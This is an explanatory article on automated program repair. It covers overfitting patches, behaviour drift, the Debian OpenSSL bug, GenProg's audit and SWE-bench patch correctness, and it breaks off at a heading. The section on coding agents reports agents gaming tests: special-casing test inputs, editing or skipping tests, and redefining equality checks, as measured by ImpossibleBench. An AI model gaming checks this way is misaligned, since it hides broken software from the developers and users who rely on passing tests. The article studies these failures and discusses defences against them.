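# When automated repair changes what software does: overfitted patches, behaviour drift, and agents that fix their own code

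## What a repair is supposed to preserve

Automated program repair is the use of software to remove faults from other software. In its most widely studied form, described by Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, a tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and searches for a patch (a set of code changes) that makes every test pass. Language models that edit code now do the same job, and some systems patch themselves while they run. In all these cases, a patch can remove other behaviour along with the failure, because a program does more than its tests check.

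### The Debian OpenSSL patch

One well-documented case of this damage involved no repair tool. OpenSSL is a library of cryptographic code that servers and login programs use to generate secret keys, and Debian, a Linux distribution, ships its own modified copy. The case began with a Debian bug report, *valgrind-clean the RNG*, on 19 April 2006. Valgrind is a tool that warns when a running program uses memory that nothing has written to yet. OpenSSL's random number generator (RNG) deliberately used such memory in a few places because the leftover bytes might add a little unpredictability. Anyone using Valgrind to debug a program built on OpenSSL therefore got a flood of warnings.

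The warnings led to two lines of code containing the same call, which mixes a buffer of bytes into the generator's pool of randomness. Edge (2008) explains how they differed in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*. One line was in the function that hands out random bytes, and it mixed in whatever the caller's buffer already held, so removing it did almost no harm. The other was in the function that adds randomness to the pool, and all the good randomness from the operating system passed through that line.

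Debian's maintainer knew he did not understand the code, and on 1 May he asked the OpenSSL developers' mailing list about removing both lines. *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reproduces the exchange. Neither of the two people who gave substantive answers objected, and one, apparently an OpenSSL developer, favoured removal "if it helps with debugging". According to Cox, the person who filed the original report had proposed a correct fix, which the maintainer rejected because other parts of the code triggered the same warning.

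Debian's changelog records the change on 4 May 2006, but the edited file was in the wrong place, so the change took effect only with the version of 17 September. Debian restored the line on 7 May 2008. Six days later, its security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), told users to recreate every key they had generated with the faulty versions. The advisory credits Luciano Bello with the discovery. According to a memoir, *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), someone else had found the fault nearly a year earlier but had not reported it.

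Without that line, the generator's only varying seed was the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. According to Debian's page on the affected keys, there were 32,767 possible streams of random numbers for each of three processor types, or 98,301 in total. In *When Private Keys are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) also allowed for differences between software versions and for whether a file of stored randomness was present, and calculated 294,912 possible keys for each key size. An attacker could generate them all in hours or days. Restoring the line did not fix keys already in use. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak certificates. Of the servers that were vulnerable at the start of the survey, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later.

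A person made this patch at a tool's prompting, but repair tools automate the same sequence: a check reports a problem, someone changes the code, and the report stops. Since 15 May 2006 Debian had set the OpenSSL package to fail to build if its regression tests failed (these check that a change hasn't broken something that worked before), so the faulty version must have passed them. Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught the fault, because the output of any single process still looked perfectly random. Only a comparison between keys revealed the fault, and even that could miss it. Process IDs on one machine normally count upwards, so a tester who generated a few hundred keys in a row would have seen no repeats.

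### Tests, requirements, reliance and purpose

People can mean several things when they say that a program works, and the OpenSSL patch shows how they differ. The tests check particular results on particular inputs, and those results stayed correct. A written requirement covers more than the tests do. A function whose stated job is to add randomness to a pool should add it, and after the patch it did not. Users relied on a stranger's computer not producing the same key as theirs, though they had probably never put this into words. The system as a whole exists to keep outsiders from reading traffic or logging in.

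Much of the behaviour users rely on is unspecified, meaning that no test checks it and no written requirement describes it. For example, a program may list customers in order of registration because its first author stored them that way, and another program may read the first line of that list to find the oldest account. A patch that sorts the list by name would break the second program without failing a test or violating a written requirement.

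An oracle is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is right, such as a test, a crash detector or a reviewer. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input the "test oracle problem", and they note that without an automated oracle a human has to judge. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* defines an oracle more modestly, as a tool that helps somebody decide. The tool can err by a miss (the program did something wrong and passed) or by a false alarm (the program behaved properly and failed). Debian's patch involved both errors. Valgrind was right that OpenSSL read unwritten memory, but this did not indicate a fault in the generator, so in that sense the warning was a false alarm. The regression tests then missed the real fault.

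In research on repair, a plausible patch is one that passes every check used to validate it, and a correct patch is one that gives the intended behaviour on all inputs, including those that no check covers. A patch that is plausible but not correct is called an overfitting patch, because it fits the checks more closely than it fits the intention behind them. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms and defines a correct patch as one equivalent to the fix that the developer intended. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation in Deep Learning-Based Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead requires equivalence to the patch that the developer actually wrote, known as the reference patch. Experimenters can apply this standard because the reference patch exists, whereas the developer's intention is hard to establish. But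 the reference patch is only a stand-in for that intention, and it can be wrong, as Debian's was.

### Two sets of inputs

Of all the inputs a program could receive, let W be those on which the old program is wrong, and D those on which the patch changes what the program does. If each input has one right result, a perfect patch makes D equal to W and corrects every wrong result.

A small function from Yu and colleagues shows the two ways a repair can fail. It should return x + 1 for whole numbers from 1 to 7 and x − 1 for all others. The faulty version also returns x − 1 for 5, 6 and 7, so W = {5, 6, 7}. The repair tool has to find the range of inputs for which the function should return x + 1.

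- Suppose the tests try 0, 1, 7 and 10. The tool may settle on the range 1 to 9, and all four tests pass. The results for 8 and 9 used to be right and are now wrong, so D minus W = {8, 9}.
- Suppose they try 0, 1, 6 and 8 instead. The range 1 to 6 passes, and 7 stays as wrong as it was, so W minus D = {7}.

W minus D is the unfinished part of the repair. D minus W is behaviour drift, the changes nobody asked the repair to make. A patch can be plausible even when both sets are non-empty, as long as no test input is in either one.

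Yu and colleagues call the two failings "incomplete fixing" and "regression introduction", but neither term matches its set exactly. Incomplete fixing covers every input in W that the patch fails to correct. That includes W minus D, but also the inputs in both W and D for which the patch replaced one wrong result with another. Regression introduction coincides with drift only if any change to correct behaviour is a change for the worse, as Yu and colleagues assume.

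Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, drop that assumption. They start from a specification and call the inputs on which a program satisfies it the program's competence domain; among the inputs that the specification covers, W is the rest. Even a badly wrong program has some competence. One of their examples adds up the elements of an array numbered 0 to N − 1 when it should add up those numbered 1 to N, and it still gives the right sum whenever element 0 equals element N. A repaired program is "more-correct" than the old one if its competence domain contains the old one. Writing P and P′ for the old and new programs and Ω(s, r) for "r is an acceptable result on input s", the condition to test on each input is

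Ω(s, P(s)) ⇒ Ω(s, P′(s)).

A repaired program must produce an acceptable result wherever the original did. The two results may differ, because a specification may allow several. The repaired program may still have faults, which makes this a practical standard for software that has many.

The problem is with Ω. If the specification does not define the order of a customer list, every order is acceptable, and the patch that sorts by name passes. A rule based on the written specification therefore does not protect unspecified behaviour, which is a good reason to define drift against the old program and decide afterwards which drift is harmless.

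D is also easier to find than W. A tester can look for members of D by running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results, but nobody has a list of the inputs in W. Yu and colleagues give the example of a faulty calculator that subtracts when its first number is 10. A tool that generates tests by recording the program's current results will produce a correct test for 5 + 5, but also a wrong one that expects 10 + 8 to equal 2. The old program is a reliable oracle only outside W, and the recorded results do not show which inputs are in W. In their experiment on 224 faults in Java programs, generated tests of this kind reduced regressions for 16 of 19 affected faults but did very little for incomplete fixing. More tests taken from the old program can protect what already works, but information about what the repair should achieve has to come from another source.

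### A worked example

A company's database holds 10,000 customer records, and a function exports them all to a file. Last week someone loaded 300 records with an empty name field. The function crashes on an empty name, so every export now fails. The function's 19 tests all use records with names, and a developer adds a twentieth that exports a nameless record and checks that the function finishes without an error. A repair tool then produces a patch that skips any record with an empty name.

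All 20 tests pass and exports run again. Each export contains 9,700 records and leaves out 3% of the customers. Staff at least knew from the crash that something was wrong, but the patched function gives no sign that records are missing.

If each record is treated as an input, the inputs the program handled wrongly (W) and the inputs whose results the patch changed (D) are the same 300 nameless records. The repair looks perfect judged by the two sets alone, but the program is still wrong on those records because it now omits them instead of crashing. Comparing W with D shows whether the patch changed the program's behaviour on the right inputs, but somebody still has to check whether the new results are right.

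The answer depends on what the export is for. If the file is a backup, the patch loses data and is overfitted. If it is used to print address labels, the company may want to leave out people with no name, in which case the patch is correct. Neither the code nor the 20 tests show what the export is for.

A slightly clumsier patch also puts records in both differences. Suppose 20 of the other records have a name made up of three spaces, which also crashes the function, and 40 customers have a one-letter name. If the tool's patch skips any record whose name is shorter than two characters, the function still crashes on the 20 records and wrongly skips the 40 customers.

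| Records | Number | Old program | Patched program | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty name | 300 | crash | left out | W and D |
| Three spaces | 20 | crash | crash | W minus D |
| Single letter | 40 | exported | left out | D minus W |
| All others | 9,640 | exported | exported | neither |

The 20 tests still pass, since none of them contains a blank or one-letter name. A trial run on the real database would reveal the three-space records at once, because the export would crash, but it would not flag the 40 customers with one-letter names, whom the old program had handled properly.

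### Coding agents and the order of decisions

Many patches now come from coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code in a loop, using tools such as a file editor and a test runner. An agent's harness is the prompts, rules, tools and code that turn the model into an agent. Older repair tools typically changed a condition or a few statements, but an agent can rewrite whole files, so D can be large. An agent can also edit the tests unless its harness prevents it. Some agents can even edit their own harness, since it is also software.

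The first decision in accepting or refusing a repair is usually how much weight to give passing tests, because a tool can often pass them by deleting the functionality that fails. If a trusted version of the program exists, comparing the patched program with it shows D more directly. A reviewer must then check the differences for changes that nobody asked for. Security patches need separate care, because switching a feature off also stops the attack. When a system repairs itself while running, there may be no time for review, and the standard may have to drop from correctness to a few acceptability properties that the system must keep whatever else goes wrong. Small drifts from repeated repairs to the same code can also add up. The hardest decisions concern agents that change themselves, because a patch may alter the rule used to decide whether to accept it.

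## Repair guided only by tests

In generate-and-validate repair, a tool produces candidate patches and runs the tests on each one until a candidate passes them all. GenProg is the best-known example. In *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012), the tool received the source code of a faulty C program, one test that failed because of the fault, and usually two to six tests that passed. It had no other information about what the program was meant to do.

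GenProg works in four steps:

1. It records which statements each test runs. A statement that only the failing test runs gets a weight of 1. If a passing test runs it too, the weight drops to 0.01 or to 0. GenProg never changes a statement that the failing test does not reach.
2. It makes variants of the program by changing statements at random, favouring those with high weights. It can delete a statement, swap it with another, or insert a copy of another statement after it. GenProg writes no new code. Its copies come from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place has often written it correctly in another.
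3. It compiles each variant, runs the tests and computes a score. Variants with high scores are more likely to survive into the next round, where GenProg combines pairs of them and changes them again.
4. When a variant passes every test, GenProg strips out the edits that make no difference to the test results. What remains is the patch.

The score in step 3 is

fitness = 1 × (originally passing tests that still pass) + 10 × (originally failing tests that now pass).

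Across 16 programs, 77% of trials ended in a plausible patch. On average, the search took about six minutes and the final patch was about five lines long.

### Why one failing test gives so little guidance

Suppose a program passes six tests, worth 1 point each, and fails a seventh, worth 10. The unpatched program scores 6, and a plausible patch scores 16. A variant that contains the right check but performs it one line too late to prevent the crash still fails the seventh test, so it also scores 6. Genetic search depends on keeping and building on partial successes like this one, but they earn no extra points. Variants that pass the seventh test but break one or more of the other six score between 10 and 15. Even a variant that breaks all six scores 10, which is more than the original program.

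*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) points out that most faults in GenProg's main benchmark have only one failing test, and that genetic search can then easily become random search. RSRepair, a rival tool that made random changes from the start, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg and in fewer trials.

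A random search tends to return the most common kind of passing patch, and correct patches are rare. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of two later tools, SPR and Prophet. Among the patches those tools could generate, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude.

### A web server that loses a feature

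One of GenProg's test programs was nullhttpd, a small web server. When a browser submits a form, it sends a POST request that includes the length of the data. Version 0.5.0 of nullhttpd used that length without checking it, so an attacker could send a negative number, overflow the server's memory and take control of the server.

Le Goues and colleagues wrote six passing tests that covered ordinary page requests and POST requests. GenProg's patch sent POST data through a different server function that did check the length, and forms kept working. Without a passing test for POST, GenProg produced a patch that disabled POST requests.

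The weights in step 1 explain the difference. If no passing test sends a POST request, only the failing test runs the POST code, so all of that code gets the full weight of 1. The rule is meant to steer edits towards the fault, but it steers them towards code that no passing test runs. A reviewer can check whether any of the tests that passed before the repair run the lines the patch changes. If none do, their passing afterwards is almost no evidence that the feature still works.

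GenProg's patch for php, the interpreter for a web programming language, also removed a feature. The fault arose when a program replaced a single character throughout a very long string. After the patch, php returned the string unchanged whenever a program tried to replace a single character. Le Goues and colleagues replayed a day's 12,375 requests to a university room-booking system and saw little effect. The system called the replacement function in 28 places, but 11 of them replaced longer strings and many of the others rarely ran. A further 100,000 randomly generated requests exposed no new failures. Both checks would have reassured an operator, although the loss is obvious from reading the patch.

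Deleting code is sometimes harmless. In openldap, a directory server, GenProg removed a whole loop, which limited the server to 127 kinds of message tag. Requests to the server use only about 30, so the patch did no practical harm. But it was harmless only because openldap needs so few tags, which the tests did not check. GenProg would have made the same deletion if the server had needed 200.

### The 2015 audit

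GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in C programs. Qi and colleagues obtained those patches, along with patches from RSRepair and from AE, a tool that searches without randomness. They reran the tests that the patches had reportedly passed, then examined the patches that actually passed.

| Tool | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
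|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches produced the right output on their own tests, so most could be ruled out before anyone judged whether they fixed the bug correctly. The faulty patches had passed because many of the tests checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends, where zero normally means that nothing went wrong. This was true of 73 of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, a library that handles image files, so a patched tool could write a ruined image, or no image, and still pass. Of the 155 patches that GenProg reported for libtiff, 137 failed to produce the right output.

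The script that ran php's tests was itself written in php, and GenProg's harness ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could affect how its own tests ran. The harness also discarded the part of the result that would have shown a crash, so if a patch damaged php badly enough to crash the test script, the harness recorded a pass. Only 29 of the 196 php patches were plausible.

Nearly all the patches that did pass amounted to deleting a single statement or block, or to inserting a single early return or exit. They often looked more complicated than that. Typically, one test exercised a fault in some feature, no other test used the feature, and the patch removed it. In one libtiff case the fault was a badly written check for integer overflow. The patches took the check out, which reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code. (Qi and colleagues also found that 36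 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality, so there had been no fault to fix.)

Better tests can block wrong patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the harness, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, GenProg found no patches. For someone deciding whether to accept a repair, no patch is better than a wrong one. But stronger tests could not make GenProg find correct patches that its method was unable to build. SPR can make a wider range of changes, and its search space contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. Only 3 of those patches are in GenProg's search space.

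Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only force a condition to be always true or always false, insert a return statement, or delete a statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, as many as AE and more than GenProg or RSRepair. They did not recommend Kali for repairing software, but its patches can help a developer locate a fault, since code whose removal makes a failure disappear is usually close to the cause. Kali's results also undermined the earlier claims, because a tool that cannot add any logic had matched tools that supposedly could.

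### Held-out tests

Qi and colleagues judged correctness by studying each patch, which takes expertise and time. A method that needs less of both is to hide some tests from the repair tool and run them once the patch is finished. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) did this with 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six assignments in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. KLEE, a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a program, produced most of the other from the instructor's solution.

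In one assignment, students had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers. One student's version handled five of the six possible orderings and returned nothing for the sixth. Smith and colleagues used GenProg to repair it with the KLEE tests and withheld the instructor's tests. Two runs with different random seeds produced different patches, and both passed every KLEE test.

| Input | Right answer | Student's version | First patch | Second patch |
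|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2, 8, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | **8** | 6 |
| 6, 8, 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | **nothing** | 6 | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | **2** | 6 |

The first patch repairs one ordering but breaks two others. The second is correct. Smith and colleagues fault its equality checks, but when two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. Three of the six KLEE tests contain repeated numbers. The other three cover only three of the six orderings, and they miss both of the orderings that the first patch breaks. The two patches therefore get the same KLEE results, and GenProg returned one or the other depending on its random seed.

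In the main experiment, the tools instead worked from the instructor's tests, and the KLEE tests were held out. Smith and colleagues made 62,240 repair attempts with GenProg and as many with RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair). Each tool produced a plausible patch for more than half of the faulty programs. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests.

They also varied how many of the instructor's tests the tools could use, from a quarter to all of them. Patches made with more tests did better on the held-out suite, though the results varied widely. The source of the tests mattered more than their number. Patches guided by the instructor's tests generalised far better than patches guided by tests that KLEE generated, so filling gaps in a test suite with generated tests may not give the same protection.

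The paper's title reflects its finding that the more tests a program passed before repair, the more likely RSRepair was to break held-out tests rather than fix them. When a program was nearly right to begin with, the patched version was often worse than the original. GenProg showed a slight trend in the other direction but gained very little even on the best programs. This is a problem because software in use passes most of its tests, so it resembles the programs that repair helped least.

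The students overfitted too. They could submit as often as they liked, and each time they learned how many of the instructor's tests had passed but not what the tests were. Their final versions failed some of the KLEE tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' patches and the tools'. Beginners are a low standard of comparison, but the result shows that overfitting comes partly from working towards a pass count, for people as well as tools.

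Smith and colleagues tested two remedies, and neither made much difference. Shortening patches with GenProg's minimising step did not reduce overfitting. Combining several patches for the same fault and taking a vote on each output rarely helped, because the patches were too similar.

Later studies used bugs from real Java software. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2017), Martinez, Durieux and colleagues examined 84 plausible patches by hand and judged 11 correct. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (2020), Motwani, Soto and colleagues ran four tools on 357 defects. The share of patches that passed every test in an independent suite was 13.8% for the worst tool and under half for the best. Larger test suites again produced better patches, and higher coverage (tests that ran more of the code) went with worse ones, but both effects were tiny. Smith and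 colleagues had used the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage, so their result is better read as being about test suite size.

All of these tools have since been superseded. A language model can read the bug report and write code that appears nowhere in the program, so these rates do not apply to current systems. Held-out tests are still needed, because once a tool has used a test to choose a patch, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the patch is correct.

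### Predicting which patches are correct

Researchers have also tried to build a second check that sorts plausible patches into correct and overfitting ones without a known correct fix to compare them with. Some of these checkers run the program, such as PATCH-SIM, which compares its execution before and after the patch. It assumes that a good patch changes execution a lot on the failing test and very little on the passing tests. According to Wu and colleagues, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones in one sample. But it also rejected 16 of 194 patches written by human developers, because a legitimate repair sometimes restructures the code.

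Most recent checkers are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues built one called ComPass from BERT, a small language model that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector. They first trained BERT on pairs of code fragments that look different but do the same thing, such as a "for" loop and the equivalent "while" loop, so that it would give both fragments similar vectors. To judge a patch, ComPass computes one vector for the faulty code and one for the patched code, combines them in several ways, and passes the result to a classifier trained on 2,274 labelled patches. Of these combinations, subtracting one vector from the other mattered most for catching overfitting patches.

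ComPass labelled 88% of patches correctly when the training and test patches could come from the same projects. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on Chart, a project they had left out of the training data, accuracy fell to 81%. In a related study of more than 500 trained models, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of presenting code to a classifier: hand-picked features, a sequence of words, a syntax tree, or a graph of how control and data flow through the program. Graphs did best, at about 84%.

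Such figures don't show what individual mistakes look like. In one case, ComPass classed a faulty patch as correct. The patch was meant to fix a Java function that returned an empty result for the text "--" instead of rejecting it as an invalid number. It added a check for missing input, which looked like a sensible precaution, but an earlier line already handled missing input, so the new code could never run.

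Accuracy also depends on the mix of patches. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) tested six published checkers, not including ComPass, on patches that repair tools produced under the same conditions. In the larger set, from ten older repair tools, only about one patch in six was correct. The best checker, LLM4PatchCorrect, classified 80% of the patches correctly. It caught 87% of the overfitting patches but recognised only 45% of the correct ones. At those rates, it approved about 57 of the 127 correct patches and 87 of the 671 overfitting ones, so most of the patches it approved were wrong.

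Another checker, Invalidator, had the opposite weakness, keeping 92% of the correct patches but also 65% of the overfitting ones. On a second set of patches, written by a language model, the best checker was 62% accurate, and none clearly beat chance on a measure that accounts for the uneven mix of correct and overfitting patches.

Williams and colleagues then asked whether a checker saves a developer any reading. They compared each one with picking patches at random. If there are N patches and K of them are correct, the chance that a developer who reads n of them at random will find at least one correct patch is

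1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five patches, two of them correct, reading two gives a 70% chance. Random picking did better than the checkers in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the checker. One reason is that there is little reading to save: an earlier study had found that a repair tool typically produces only about two different plausible patches for a fault.

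The comparison assumes that the developer recognises a correct patch on reading it, so it does not justify skipping the review. It also does not show how well the newest language models would judge patches. The only general-purpose chatbot model in ComPass's comparison was GPT-3.5, which scored 62% and is years out of date. Wu and colleagues advise retesting any checker before using it on the multi-file patches that coding agents produce, since checkers have done worse each time researchers gave them a new kind of patch. On current evidence, a classifier's approval is a poor reason to accept a patch.

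### Coding agents and the tests they can see

A coding agent usually starts from a written description of a problem, and there may be no failing test. Many agents therefore write a test themselves, then revise the code until the test passes. But an agent that has misread the description will put the same misreading into both the code and the test.

Wu and colleagues report a controlled study of test-guided repair on 449 tasks with two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Among first attempts that passed the generated tests, 50 of Claude's 229 patches (22%) and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 (33%) failed the held-out evaluation. After the models revised their code in response to the test results, the number of patches that passed the generated tests rose by 22 for each model. The number that also passed the held-out evaluation rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o, so most of the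 apparent gain was overfitting.

These failures could all be honest mistakes. An agent also has ways to pass that GenProg didn't have, because it can write new code and may be able to edit the tests. In the customer-export example, an agent could add a line that returns early for the particular record in the twentieth test, which is called special-casing the test. It could also delete the test's check or mark the test to be skipped. In all three cases, the test run would report success, but the next real export would still crash.

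*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes three ways an agent can pass a test when patching a security fault. It can write a patch that the maintainer would accept, satisfy the test by disabling the feature or special-casing the attack input, or find the answer, for instance in the project's version history or on the internet. A score that counts passes includes all three.

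Special-casing is hard to count in ordinary tasks because someone has to judge each patch by reading it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by altering the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected value. A solution that follows the instructions then fails, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate. Agents cheated in ways ranging from editing the tests to redefining how the value under test is compared for equality. The rate also varied with the prompt's wording and the agent's access to the tests, so it is a property of the model and its harness together.

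Stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones in these experiments, so a patch does not deserve more trust just because a more capable model wrote it. But every altered task was impossible to solve honestly, so the rates do not estimate how often a model would tamper with a test during an ordinary repair. They also describe models from 2025, not current ones.

### Blind overfitting and recognised shortcuts

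GenProg had no information about what POST requests were for. It disabled them because deleting the code was an easy change that passed the tests, and the problem went away when Le Goues and colleagues added one test for POST. An agent that special-cases a test, by contrast, has the written description of the task and has read the test closely enough to copy a value from it. That is enough information to recognise that the line it is adding is not a repair.

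When a patch fails a held-out test, its code often shows whether the repair was an honest mistake or a shortcut, which the failure alone does not. Incomplete logic, such as a check that handles empty names but not blank ones, points to an honest mistake. A value that appears only in the test, or an edit to the test files themselves, points to a shortcut. Even these signs can have an innocent explanation. Developers sometimes treat the tests as more authoritative than the written description, and an agent that follows a wrong test may be doing the same unless its instructions specify which takes precedence.

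The two cases need different remedies. Each added test rules out some wrong patches from a blind search, but an agent that looks for shortcuts can also copy the expected value from any test it can read. With such an agent, it helps to keep some tests hidden until it has finished, make the visible ones read-only, and run the final check from a clean copy that the agent has never been able to change. The php case supports using a clean copy with any repair tool, since GenProg's patches corrupted their own test runs without any intent.

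Unlike GenProg, an agent can also stop and report that the tests and the description disagree. A harness that counts only passing runs as success discourages this. If the instructions allow such a report, the person responsible for the software learns about the conflict before accepting a patch that hides it.

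## Comparing a patched program with a trusted version

A hidden test checks only the inputs its writer thought of. If a trusted version of the program exists, a tester can instead search for inputs on which the patched and trusted versions behave differently. This is called differential testing. The tester doesn't need to work out the right results beforehand, because the trusted version supplies them.

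In repair experiments, the trusted version is usually the program with the reference patch applied. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for security patches, uses that version rather than the unpatched program because a fix may be meant to change some behaviour.

### How PatchDiff finds a difference

Two versions of a large program agree on nearly every input, so a search needs to aim at the code that changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, built a tool called PatchDiff to do this. It takes an agent's patch and the reference patch for the same issue (a bug report or request filed with a software project) and works in five steps:

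1. It skips any patch that matches the reference apart from comments. For the rest, it builds one copy of the program with each patch.
2. It runs the project's existing tests on both copies and records the call traces, meaning the chains of function calls that lead from a test to a changed function. The first function in each chain that isn't test code becomes a target. Developers call that function directly in their tests, so they probably have firm expectations about what it does.
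3. It keeps at most ten targets, preferring those with short chains, because a model can more easily see how the changed code affects them. It also collects the source code of the functions along each chain.
4. It gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches, this code and sample traces, and prompts it to write tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other. The model writes ten test files for each target and gets two rounds to repair tests that fail under both patches.
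5. It throws out tests that enter the program through some function other than a target. It then runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch, and keeps the test only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

Wang and colleagues compared PatchDiff with two general-purpose test generators on 133 patches. PatchDiff found differences for 56 of them, and the other tools found none. The comparison was uneven, because one generator crashed on most of the patches and the other often could not set up the projects' software.

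### A validity check switched off

Sympy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its Point2D object represents a point in the plane and rejects imaginary coordinates with an error. In Sympy's "evaluate(False)" mode, which leaves expressions unsimplified, it rejected even the point (1, 2). The check took the imaginary part of each coordinate and raised the error if the result counted as true. The imaginary part of 1 normally simplifies to 0, which Python counts as false, but with evaluation off it stayed an unsimplified expression, which Python counts as true.

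The developers changed the condition so that the check rejects a coordinate only if sympy can establish that its imaginary part is not zero. An agent called CodeStory added the line "if evaluate:" above the unchanged condition, so that the check runs only when evaluation is on. Both patches make (1, 2) work and passed the tests for the issue. PatchDiff produced a test that tries to create the point (i, 1) with evaluation off. The developers' version correctly raises the error, while the agent's version creates the invalid point.

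Real points created with evaluation off belong to W, the inputs the old program got wrong, and both patches correct them. Imaginary points created with evaluation off belong to D minus W, because the old program rightly rejected them and the agent's patch accepts them. Like GenProg's deletions, the agent's patch removes the failure by removing a feature, but the loss is hard to see because the new line looks like a sensible condition. Wang and colleagues had to read the definitions of two other functions before they could judge it without the test.

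### How many passing patches are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix. The benchmark then runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues examined 877 plausible patches from three agents: CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

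They first ran all of each project's tests, ignoring failures that concerned only coding style. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. One failing patch changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, so an existing decoding function could no longer read it. This check needs no reference patch, so anyone considering a repair can run it.

PatchDiff then found a difference from the reference in 260 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed the full test suite. Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, usually because the issue did not specify which behaviour was right.

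For 100 plausible patches, the arithmetic runs as follows:

- PatchDiff finds a difference in about 30. If 28.6% of these are wrong, that makes 8.5 wrong patches.
- The full test suite catches another 2.6 for which PatchDiff found no difference (23 of the 877).
- The total is about 11 wrong patches.

The agents' benchmark scores are too high as a result. Three agents each attempted 500 issues, and 877 of the 1,500 attempts produced plausible patches, for an average score of 58.5%. If 11% of those patches are wrong, the average is inflated by 0.11 × 58.5, or 6.4 percentage points, which is the figure in the body of the paper. The abstract gives 6.2, which does not follow from the published counts (without rounding, they come to 6.5).

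The 11% includes none of the undecided patches. If all of them were wrong, it would rise to about 31%, and any wrong patches that neither method caught would raise it further. The 28.6% comes from a sample of 77, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Wu and colleagues use the raw counts and treat whether the results extend to all 877 patches as dependent on how the sample was drawn.

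The problem persists with newer agents. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) retested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the same benchmark at the end of 2025. They had a language model write extra tests for the code around each fix. The model then wrote subtly wrong versions of the reference patch, and they added tests to catch those that still passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

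In one example from Yu, Cao and colleagues, the reference patch converts a database password to text before passing it on. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting it, although they fail if the password is a number. The researchers count all such failures as errors and have no "undecided" category, which may partly explain why their figure is higher than 11%.

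### Kinds of difference

Wang and colleagues also sorted the 77 sampled patches by what caused the difference.

| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour, but in different ways | 36 |
| The agent's patch makes an extra change | 21 |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 |
| The agent's patch leaves out a change | 4 |

Extra changes outnumbered omissions by about five to one. In 13 of the 21 cases, the agent added code to cover more situations, such as safety checks or handling for special inputs. In the other 8, it changed the program's main logic. Such additions can make a program more robust, but faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 patches that were certainly wrong.

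Drift was the most common fault in those 22 patches. Half of them resolved the issue but broke something unrelated to it, as the Point2D patch did. Six fixed only part of the problem. Three contained an unnecessary edit that did harm, such as a repeated line that put duplicate entries in a list. The last two contained simple mistakes, such as a reference to an undefined error type.

### When the reference is wrong or arbitrary

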